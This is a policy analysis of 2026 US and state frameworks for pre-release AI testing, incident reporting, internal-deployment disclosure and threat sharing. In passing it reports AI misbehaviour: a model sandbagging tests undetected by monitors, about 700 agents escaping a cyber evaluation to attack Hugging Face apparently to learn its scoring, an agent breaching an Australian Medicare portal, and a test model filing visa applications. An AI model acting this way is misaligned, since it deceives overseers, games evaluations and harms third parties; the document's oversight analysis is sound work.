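The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows what the three lengths would mean in practice. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26, 2026. At the government's request, it instead opened the model that day only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. News of the administration's approval for a wider launch came on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public launch followed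 on July 9.

The dates below are hypothetical because the framework did not exist yet. They show when OpenAI would have had to hand over GPT-5.6 to give the government the full window before June 26. Working days exclude weekends and federal holidays.

| Length of window | Government gets the model | Working days before partners get it | Total days before public launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days (May draft) | March 28 | 62 | 103 |
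| 30 days (signed order) | May 27 | 21 | 43 |
| 14 days (some in industry) | June 12 | 9 | 27 |

With nine working days, officials could run automated cyber tests and perhaps investigate one or two surprising results. With 21, experts could also attack realistic targets with the model's help and discuss fixes with the lab. A study that compares volunteers with and without the model would be hard to fit in unless researchers had designed it and recruited the volunteers beforehand. The 90-day window allows time for such a study, but OpenAI might still have been training the model in March, so officials could have spent weeks testing a version that the company never released.

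The release from which the 30 days are counted back also matters. If the 30 days ran to public release on July 9, OpenAI could have waited until June 9 to hand over the model, and the government would have had it for only 17 days before the partners did. The 13-day difference is the length of the partner stage, so the wording matters more when partners have a model to themselves for months. A lab that skips the partner stage has no partner release to count back from, and the order does not provide for that case.

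### Who gets a model early

Early access gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that could benefit from covered models. It separately created a clearinghouse to coordinate software repairs.

Anthropic had already tried this approach with Claude Mythos Preview. It shared the model with 50 organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software. When Anthropic planned to add another 70, the White House objected, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Officials cited national security and doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. So the White House was influencing the choice of partners before the order gave it a formal role.

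A joint choice makes sense because the lab knows which customers can use the model well, and the government knows which power companies and hospitals are most exposed. But the order has no criteria for choosing and no rule for settling disagreements. It is also unclear whether a foreign government could qualify.

Being chosen as a partner is valuable because it gives an organisation a powerful tool weeks before its competitors. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warns that an administration could secretly reward its friends, for example by approving one political party's national committee as a partner and not the other's. That example is hypothetical, but an organisation that officials passed over would have no public standard to use in challenging their decision.

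The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish the criteria for selecting organisations after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function, so a regional water company might qualify because many people depend on its systems, even if it is small and has no connections in Washington. Officials could still apply published criteria unevenly, but odd decisions would be easier to spot. NIST could publish the criteria without revealing any test question or the threshold, so there is little security reason to keep them secret.

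### Who decides that a model is covered

The NSA is an obvious candidate to judge models' hacking ability. It breaks into foreign computer networks and defends American military ones, so its staff know what a serious attack requires. Still, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed over who should test models. Under the signed order, three departments share the work on the benchmark, but the NSA director makes the final decision.

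The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark contained tasks that look difficult but that hackers already do with free software, the official would label harmless models as covered, and nobody outside the process could see why. The opposite mistake would be worse, because a dangerous model could be labeled as not covered and reach the public without review.

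The NSA also wants to use the models itself. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba said in August. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was already using a version of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A lower threshold would bring the NSA more models under the framework, so the agency has an interest in where the threshold is set, though there is no evidence that this has influenced its decision. The order requires the framework to include limits on use, but outsiders can't tell how strict they are without seeing the text.

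To provide a check, the Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centers, which are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. It names four with experience in AI and cybersecurity: MITRE's national security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would choose which of them could act as assessors. Federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

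The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the labs they would assess. An experienced outside assessor could catch a badly designed task or a testing error. But these centres already work with the agencies whose judgment they would be checking, and an assessor may hesitate to embarrass a major client. The plan would therefore do more to prevent technical mistakes than political ones. It would be a stronger check if the assessor could send any disagreement to Congress as well as to the NSA.

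An extra assessor also takes time. The Federation considers the delay manageable because the centres already exist. This argument is most convincing if the centres review the benchmark before a model arrives. If they had to repeat every test, they could use up much of the 30 days.

### Whether 30 days is enough

The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. This problem is more serious when officials know less about the model. A new version of a model they tested three months earlier may need only a few comparisons, but an unfamiliar model with new tools may take weeks just to set up properly.

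Fixing a problem can take longer than finding it. OpenAI repaired the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a day. Astra had far more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. If officials discovered abilities like Astra's on day 25, the lab would have five days to respond before partners were due to get the model. The lab could postpone the release, but the order would not require it to.

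A longer test can also miss an ability that the model conceals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform in tests, could do so without its monitors detecting it.

Regular contact between testers and labs would help more than a somewhat longer testing window. UK AISI's weekly work with OpenAI let testers learn how the safeguards worked and check each change. If CAISI or the NSA followed a model this way during development, they could use the last 30 days before release for a final check. A lab without such a relationship would have to fit all the testing into those 30 days, along with its engineers' explanations of how the model works.

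### Why the order covers only cyber

The order followed the spring's alarm over Mythos and similar models. There are also technical reasons to test hacking abilities first. A computer can often check whether an attack worked, so testers can run hundreds of attempts in a day. Early access also helps defenders directly, because they can use the model to find and fix software flaws before the model's release.

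Biological risks are harder to test for than cyber risks, and harder to defend against once found. Testers have to use harmless substitutes for the real task and argue about how much the results prove. Hospitals also can't protect people from a new pathogen as quickly as a software company can repair a program. But a biological weapon made with a model's help could kill far more people than most cyberattacks. The order covers a model that could give such help only if the model is also good at hacking.

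CAISI's agreements partly fill this gap by allowing tests for biological and chemical risks, but they don't provide the same process. The order has no threshold for biological ability, and its arrangements for trusted partners apply only to covered models. The framework reportedly refers to "national security risks", which could be read to cover more than cybersecurity, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments.

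If the benchmark also covered biology, the Energy Department or health agencies would have to help judge the results, because the NSA has no special expertise in disease. Officials would also need different partners, such as vaccine developers and the companies that make synthetic DNA.

### Models outside the window

The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Testing before release would be especially useful for these models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The exclusion fits a wider policy of promoting American open models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that, on the day the White House told developers about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted such models to become the world's preferred choice.

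Supporters of the exclusion can argue that Chinese developers would not submit their models, so a review would slow down only the American ones. That is a reason to keep the review short, but it doesn't make American open models safer. CAISI can still offer to test these models under voluntary agreements, which developers can decline.

The order's 30-day window is counted back from a planned release, so it never opens for a model that a lab doesn't plan to release. A lab can ask whether a model under development is covered, but the order doesn't provide for access to a model that will only run inside the company.

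A model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its security. It now says that models could take unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after release. A review timed to a product launch comes too late to prevent an accident during development.

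CAISI's agreements go further than the order on pre-release testing, because the office has already tested leading models that were still unreleased. But it can test such a model only when a lab offers one.

### Mandatory evaluation with a deadline

OpenAI's June blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models, without giving CAISI a veto. The evaluation would assess the model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains given both. It would cover cyber, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. The lab would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Clear thresholds would determine when a later version needed a new evaluation, so labs would not have to repeat the process for every small update.

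OpenAI would let labs release a model when CAISI misses its deadline, so that a shortage of testers or computers does not delay a product indefinitely. But the most unusual models take longest to understand, so they would be the most likely to be released untested. A lab could also cause the delay by sending incomplete information. Congress could prevent that by starting the testing period only when CAISI has a working model and the documents it needs.

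Another part of the blueprint would soften the deadline rule. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. A lab that released a model after a missed deadline might lose government customers until the model had a recognised evaluation. This would matter much more to a company with large federal contracts than to one that sells only to consumers.

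For models used inside labs, OpenAI proposes regular assessments that don't depend on a launch. Organisations certified by CAISI would examine a lab's most capable internal models, its security and its monitoring, and report to CAISI. They would also measure how much AI was speeding up the lab's research. This is the most direct answer in either plan to the problem of unreleased models. It would work only if the assessors could find out which models a lab had, rather than assessing only those it chose to mention.

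When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June, it said that this kind of government vetting should not become normal practice in the long run, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). That position is consistent with the blueprint, under which officials would evaluate a model but the lab would decide who gets it and when.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider letting the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. It argues that a president may sometimes need to act quickly, and that setting out the power and its limits in writing is safer than leaving a president to improvise without limits. One objection is that presidents would use the power too often or against companies they disliked, and that a court might take months to correct them.

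OpenAI's approach is reasonable for a model that stays on a company's computers. If a problem comes to light after launch, the lab can add safeguards or withdraw the model, although some harm may already have occurred. The approach is much weaker for an open-weight model, because publishing a warning doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A narrow power to delay releases would be most useful for open-weight models, but the current framework doesn't review them at all.

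## Reports that labs send to government

In June 2023, three leading labs promised the British government "early access" to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that access alone would give officials enough warning, so they proposed a pilot scheme based on written reports. For each very large or very general model, a lab would send officials a "training run report" before training began, then fuller reports during training, before release and after release. Ideally, officials would receive these reports at least a month before training and a month before release.

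The lab would list every evaluation it had run, the results, and the safeguards in place during testing. It would also report the number and type of chips, the length of training, and the location and owner of the machines. Officials could use the computing figures for forecasting, since models trained with more computing power have usually been more capable. Mulani and Whittlestone thought one policy manager and two technical experts could run the pilot. They worried that labs would avoid tests that might produce bad news, and suggested limiting how officials could use the reports, perhaps with protection from liability.

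Britain does not appear to have run such a pilot. In October 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology recommended in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* that labs voluntarily share information with government, but Britain put most of its effort into testing models through what became UK AISI. The closest thing to a training run report was what President Biden's 2023 executive order required from American labs until the order was repealed.

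Labs' current reporting duties come mostly from state and European law. These laws require little information about computing and much more about accidents. Labs file incident reports when something goes wrong and risk summaries on a fixed schedule. Some laws also protect employees who tell officials what their employer left out of its reports.

### Incident reports

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and other states have copied its definition of a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a lab must report the theft or alteration of a model's parameters, or unauthorised access to them, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies when a lab loses control of a model. A lab must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously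 injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The injury condition leaves a large gap in reporting. If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's best model, the lab would normally not have to tell California until somebody was hurt. By then, the warning would be less useful to officials.

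A lab must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to McGuireWoods (2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine says the 15-day duty applies only to large developers, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says it applies to every frontier developer.

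Under SB 53, California's emergency office and attorney general may pass a lab's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. The public cannot obtain the reports under the state's records law, but the office will publish anonymous totals every year from 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a lab that fails to report. The law does not let the emergency office order a lab to fix the problem it reports.

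New York and Illinois use almost the same definition but allow only 72 hours to report. The 72 hours start when a lab has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the lab can't wait for a full investigation. New York's amended RAISE Act, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), sends the reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. That office can forward them to other government bodies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, requires labs to report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

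Neither state requires much detail. A report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' forms must also include a field for whether the incident involved internal use. A lab could comply with one paragraph, and officials would have to ask for anything more, though New York's office can adopt rules that require more information after an incident.

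In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines that depend on the type of incident. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a lab has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because other possible victims may still have time to protect themselves.

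### Two federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would remove the condition that someone must be injured before labs have to report a stolen model or loss of control. Obernolte introduced it in July 2026 with Trahan's support, as a narrower version of their June draft. Labs would have 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, instead of the 15 days in the draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, counts four kinds of reportable incident in the bill, three of which require no harm.

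An incident report under this bill could lead the Commerce secretary to suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue a lab that failed to file them. These powers make the reports more useful, but they also give a lab's lawyers more reason to word the reports cautiously.

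The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), proposed by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require labs to report accidents and dangerous model abilities to the Commerce secretary within seven days, or sooner if the danger were continuing. Such abilities include speeding up cyberattacks or helping make a biological weapon. Labs would also have to report near misses in which luck, rather than their safeguards, prevented serious harm. The secretary would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about urgent reports within 48 hours.

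In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the lab that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate or penalise the lab. There are exceptions for preventing danger and for enforcing the reporting duty. A regulator could also act on the same facts if it learned them independently. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan did not settle whether a regulator could do this. Moran's approach is better because a lab could not escape liability for an accident by reporting it first.

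Other members of Congress have proposed similar measures. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is meant to improve the tracking of AI incidents. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill by Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would require incident reports and let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous models.

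All of these proposals depend on definitions that officials may take years to settle. Khan compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident under that law. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", so the term might cover an agent that ignores one instruction, which a busy lab may see every day. Officials will receive thousands of trivial reports if the definition is too broad, and labs will decide for themselves what the government needs to know if it is too narrow.

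### Regular summaries of risk

Officials learn from incident reports only about dangers that have already caused an incident, so California, New York and Illinois also require large labs to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would create the same requirement at the federal level. These summaries may be the only regular information a government gets about a model that a lab never plans to release, because the testing window under Executive Order 14409 never opens for such a model.

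A lab can propose a different schedule, but in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to it. In California, the lab only has to specify a "reasonable schedule" in writing, according to the law as quoted on the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

The larger weakness is that the laws barely specify what the summaries must contain. They require a summary of "any assessment", so a lab that assesses its models superficially can send a superficial summary. The agencies must restrict access to these documents, which protects trade secrets but also prevents outside experts from noticing a poor one. New York's office can share the summaries with other government bodies, some of which may understand them better.

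The EU's Code of Practice uses a different document, a model report in which the developer describes how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to build, oversee or test other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies which facts about internal deployment a lab should disclose.

### Disclosures by employees

An employee may know that an incident report was late or that a risk summary left something out. California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. In Illinois, such an employee can go to the emergency management agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee has no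 deadline and doesn't have to prove that an incident occurred.

Labs in Illinois may not punish an employee for such a disclosure or use a contract to prevent it. A large lab must also offer an anonymous internal channel and update the employee every month on its investigation. Its directors and officers, except any whom the employee has accused, see the complaints and responses every quarter. The attorney general can take reports through an existing workplace hotline and sue the lab for breaking the reporting rules.

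The definition of a protected employee is narrow. An engineer who trains models and sees a colleague switch off a monitor may not count as someone responsible for managing risk. That engineer still has rights under Illinois's general whistleblower law, but many people will not know which law covers them, and that uncertainty alone may stop them from reporting.

New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, although the state's general labour law offers some protection. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act does not. The Act would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident confidentially, but it would not stop the lab from dismissing an employee it identified. This omission is serious because most other parts of the reporting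 system depend on what the company chooses to write.

### The duties compared

| Law or bill | Status | Deadline for incidents | Loss of control without injury | Who receives incident reports | Regular reports on internal use | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days | Usually not reportable | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months | Yes |
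| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Usually not reportable | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months | Not in this law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Most duties begin January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Usually not reportable | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Every three months | Yes |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act's duties for these models apply; Code is voluntary | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Depends on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Part of the report on each model | Under a separate EU directive |
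| FRONTIER Act | House bill | 72 hours | Reportable | Under Secretary of Commerce | Every three months | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill | 7 days | Reportable for covered models | Commerce secretary | None | No |

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law. The federal bills are much less certain to become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Moran's bill went to the same committee in June.

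From January, a lab could have to report one accident to three states, on two different deadlines, and to the AI Office. New York and Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, though New York would still want a copy of each report. The FRONTIER Act would override all three states' rules on incident reporting. OpenAI supports mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection. But in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), urged states to copy one another's laws so that labs would not face different rules in each state.

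A single federal report would save work, and the FRONTIER Act's definition is better than the states'. But if Congress overrode the state laws before the new federal office had staff, no one there would be able to read the labs' reports. Congress could avoid this by keeping labs' duties under state law in force until the federal system was working.

### What to disclose about internal deployment

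Charnock and colleagues propose questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance that could make the quarterly summaries more informative. The questions cover any model that does "privileged" work inside a lab, such as writing training code, producing training data or testing other models. A model counts even if the public can also use it, because the risk comes from what it can access inside the company.

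A lab would report on capabilities by explaining how its internal models relate to its public ones and where the internal models are much stronger. It would also give the internal models' scores on tests of AI research and programming, and the share of its internal computing that they use. These figures could show a sudden jump in ability, or a lab shifting its resources toward automated research. They could also reveal a new training run to competitors, who might then speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive figures to regulators first and publishing only rounded or delayed versions. They acknowledge that the best models may be close to the maximum score on the tests they name, so regulators would need to replace those tests regularly.

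The questions on usage cover which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. The answers would help officials judge how far a mistake could spread. A model that writes code for an engineer to check can do less damage than one that changes its successor's training data for several days unsupervised. Labs may fear that answering will expose valuable working methods or attract criticism. Giving the public a general description and regulators a detailed one would reduce the risk of exposure, but a regulator might still dislike what it learned.

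A lab reporting on its safety measures would describe how it monitors its models, how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how the models score on tests for deceptive behaviour. Outside experts can find weaknesses that a lab has missed. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But a detailed description of a monitor could help a hacker or a misbehaving model evade it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore share training methods more freely than the details of particular safeguards.

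Governance covers who can use the internal models, which uses the lab forbids, and what it will do if a model behaves badly. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for misaligned behaviour before wide internal use. Officials could use governance information to look for the risk that a few insiders control a very powerful system. Weak rules might embarrass a lab, or the lab might defend them by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones.

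A more serious risk is that labs will stop looking for problems they would have to disclose, as Mulani and Whittlestone feared in 2023. Keeping the reports confidential reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Requiring labs to list the tests they decided not to run, with reasons, would help because avoiding a test would then also leave a record.

If a lab cannot answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four things: the bad behaviour it watches for and its planned response, the gap in ability between its internal and public models, its safety measures, and the share of training-system changes that experts review. These priorities are sensible, but only the last requires a number, so a lab could answer the others in reassuring general terms. The researchers propose that labs report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They did not estimate the cost, but they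 expect most of it to come from setting up the first report.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test of these laws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how their cybersecurity evaluation was scored. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly that month.

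SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force, and it probably did not require a report. No deaths or injuries were known, and the damage was far below $1 billion. California could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because they used an unauthorised message board when they were supposed to be isolated, but it would also have to show that this deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Even if that argument succeeded, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report. The New York and Illinois laws would have raised the same question, with a 72-hour deadline.

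The FRONTIER Act would have more clearly required OpenAI to report the incident, because agents that leave a test and attack another company are a plain case of loss of control. OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that this had happened. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin called a break-out that week "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

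Moran's bill would have required a report within seven days if the Commerce secretary had already designated the models as covered. The bill exempts behaviour that a lab provokes solely through a test designed for that purpose. OpenAI might have tried to use this exemption because the agents were in a hacking test, but the test was not meant to produce an attack on a real company. The EU's Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cyberattack. But the AI Act applies to models on the European market, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a model still in testing.

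A reporting law would have set a fixed deadline for reporting the attack, created a formal record, and perhaps given officials an earlier chance to warn other companies. Even without such a law, officials could learn of the attack because OpenAI disclosed it publicly within weeks.

### The Medicare breach

A month earlier, in June, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

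At least nine weeks therefore passed between the breach and the notification. Suppose the breach happened on June 30, the last possible day, and OpenAI noticed it at once. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 3, Moran's seven-day deadline on July 7, and California's 15-day deadline on July 15. If OpenAI had waited until September 1 to file, the maximum fine would have been $60 million under the FRONTIER Act and $112 million under Moran's bill, because both count each day as a new violation. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and it probably didn't cover the breach because the breach caused no known injury.

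The assumption that OpenAI noticed at once matters because all of these deadlines start when a lab discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred. A lab that doesn't check its agents' records for two months could report late without breaking the law. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, Fortune, October 2026). A reporting law should therefore also require labs to keep records of what their agents do and review them promptly.

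Even a prompt American report might not have reached Australia. The FRONTIER Act would have sent it to the Commerce Department, with no duty to tell the foreign government whose system the agent had entered. Moran's bill lets the secretary share reports with other US agencies but does not mention foreign governments. Australia's data breach law mainly requires the organisation that holds the records to notify, and that organisation may not know that anyone has broken in. Requiring labs to tell the owner of any system that their agents enter without permission would fill this gap more directly than another report to the US government.

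### The Super Intelligence Force's warning

In October 2026, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force told labs that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", Stan reported. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's planned early-warning system is also meant to cover jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards).

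The warning came without a new law or rule. It leaves unclear whether "delayed" means three days or three weeks, and whether a harmless visa application is as urgent as a stolen model. Labs may still comply because they depend on the administration's goodwill for contracts and launches. But they will report most reliably if the task force publishes a deadline, a list of reportable events and the name of the office that will receive the reports.

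### Checking a lab's own account

Even a prompt report may be wrong. In November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said it understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had seen internal data for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research.

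Such an understatement may be accidental, since staff may rely on old measurements or disagree about how much of a speedup to credit to AI. New York and Illinois forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act's rule against false statements covers only the reports that labs publish when they release a model, although other federal law already makes it a crime to lie to an agency. None of these rules would help much with an honest mistake.

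Charnock and colleagues argue that labs have little incentive to mislead, because their published safety frameworks create a record that regulators can later use against the labs. That record is only useful if somebody can compare it with the facts. METR could make that comparison because Anthropic gave it access. If the same understatement had appeared in a confidential quarterly summary to California, no outside evaluator would have seen it.

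Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative before the assessment was published, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern about publication, but a weak reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator with secure computers and security-cleared staff.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large labs from 2028, but the auditors will mainly check whether a lab follows its own framework and the law's requirements. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the very largest labs by giving a licensed private organisation access to their records, staff and systems. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the labs' safety measures were adequate, including for internal models.

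Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a plan that fits the Anthropic case more closely. Labs would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI was automating their research, with figures an auditor could check. They would have to report any material change within four business days. Government examiners would inspect the labs continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, and an incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination.

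The four-day rule is valuable because a lab's research may speed up considerably within a single quarter. But the plan would need far more expert staff than the government now has. Until the government can hire more experts, the cheapest improvement would be to let state and federal agencies show the confidential summaries to a few cleared outside evaluators, who could compare them with a lab's internal data.

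## Threat and vulnerability information for labs

Labs need some information that only a government can collect. Intelligence agencies watch foreign spies and hackers, so they may learn of a planned theft before the targeted lab does. Officials also know secrets about weapons, and the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

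A government can also compare information from several labs, and may find that strange accounts each lab treats as ordinary fraud belong to a single group.

Agencies have long experience of running facilities at different levels of security, and CSET points out that they can share their methods with labs without revealing a source. CSET also warns that protecting a model's parameters from a foreign state could take years, because the lab has to secure the model while many untrusted people are using it. Labs therefore need this advice well before any specific warning arrives.

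### The channels and their members

| Channel | Status | Known participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws | Operating since July 2026 | Treasury, Defense Department and CISA; unnamed infrastructure companies and open-source groups |
| AI information-sharing centre | Under discussion in February 2026 | None |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Operating since 2023 | NSA; labs not named |
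| Frontier Model Forum | Operating; sharing agreement since March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as of November 2025 |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members voluntarily share information with one another. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell how often members use it. CSET suggests the Forum could be the national security agencies' contact for all its members. That would save officials some work, but a warning sent only to the Forum would miss xAI, Mistral and every smaller lab.

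The proposed AI information-sharing centre could have a wider membership. Banks, electricity companies and other industries already have Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where members pool warnings about hackers. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office to establish one for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" about the centre and knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

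The NSA's AI Security Center gained a larger role on June 5, 2026, when Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The memorandum requires the NSA (through the center), the Defense and Energy Departments and the director of national intelligence to work with industry to secure data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service expects that this could include shared information, joint testing and technical support. The memorandum is also meant to make the best models widely available to national security staff. The NSA therefore advises labs on security while seeking access to their products, and a lab that depends on its warnings may find it harder to refuse that access.

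### How Gold Eagle handles a software flaw

Under section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, the Treasury had until July 2 to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. Labs mainly supply information to it, because their models find many of the flaws. They also benefit from the repairs, since they use the same operating systems and cloud software as everyone else.

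If a lab's model finds a flaw in software that controls hospital equipment, the lab can report it through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Automated tools check the report, look for duplicates and rank it by urgency. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can then contact the software's maker, which writes a patch. Gold Eagle is also supposed to send the confirmed details quickly to agencies and infrastructure operators, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

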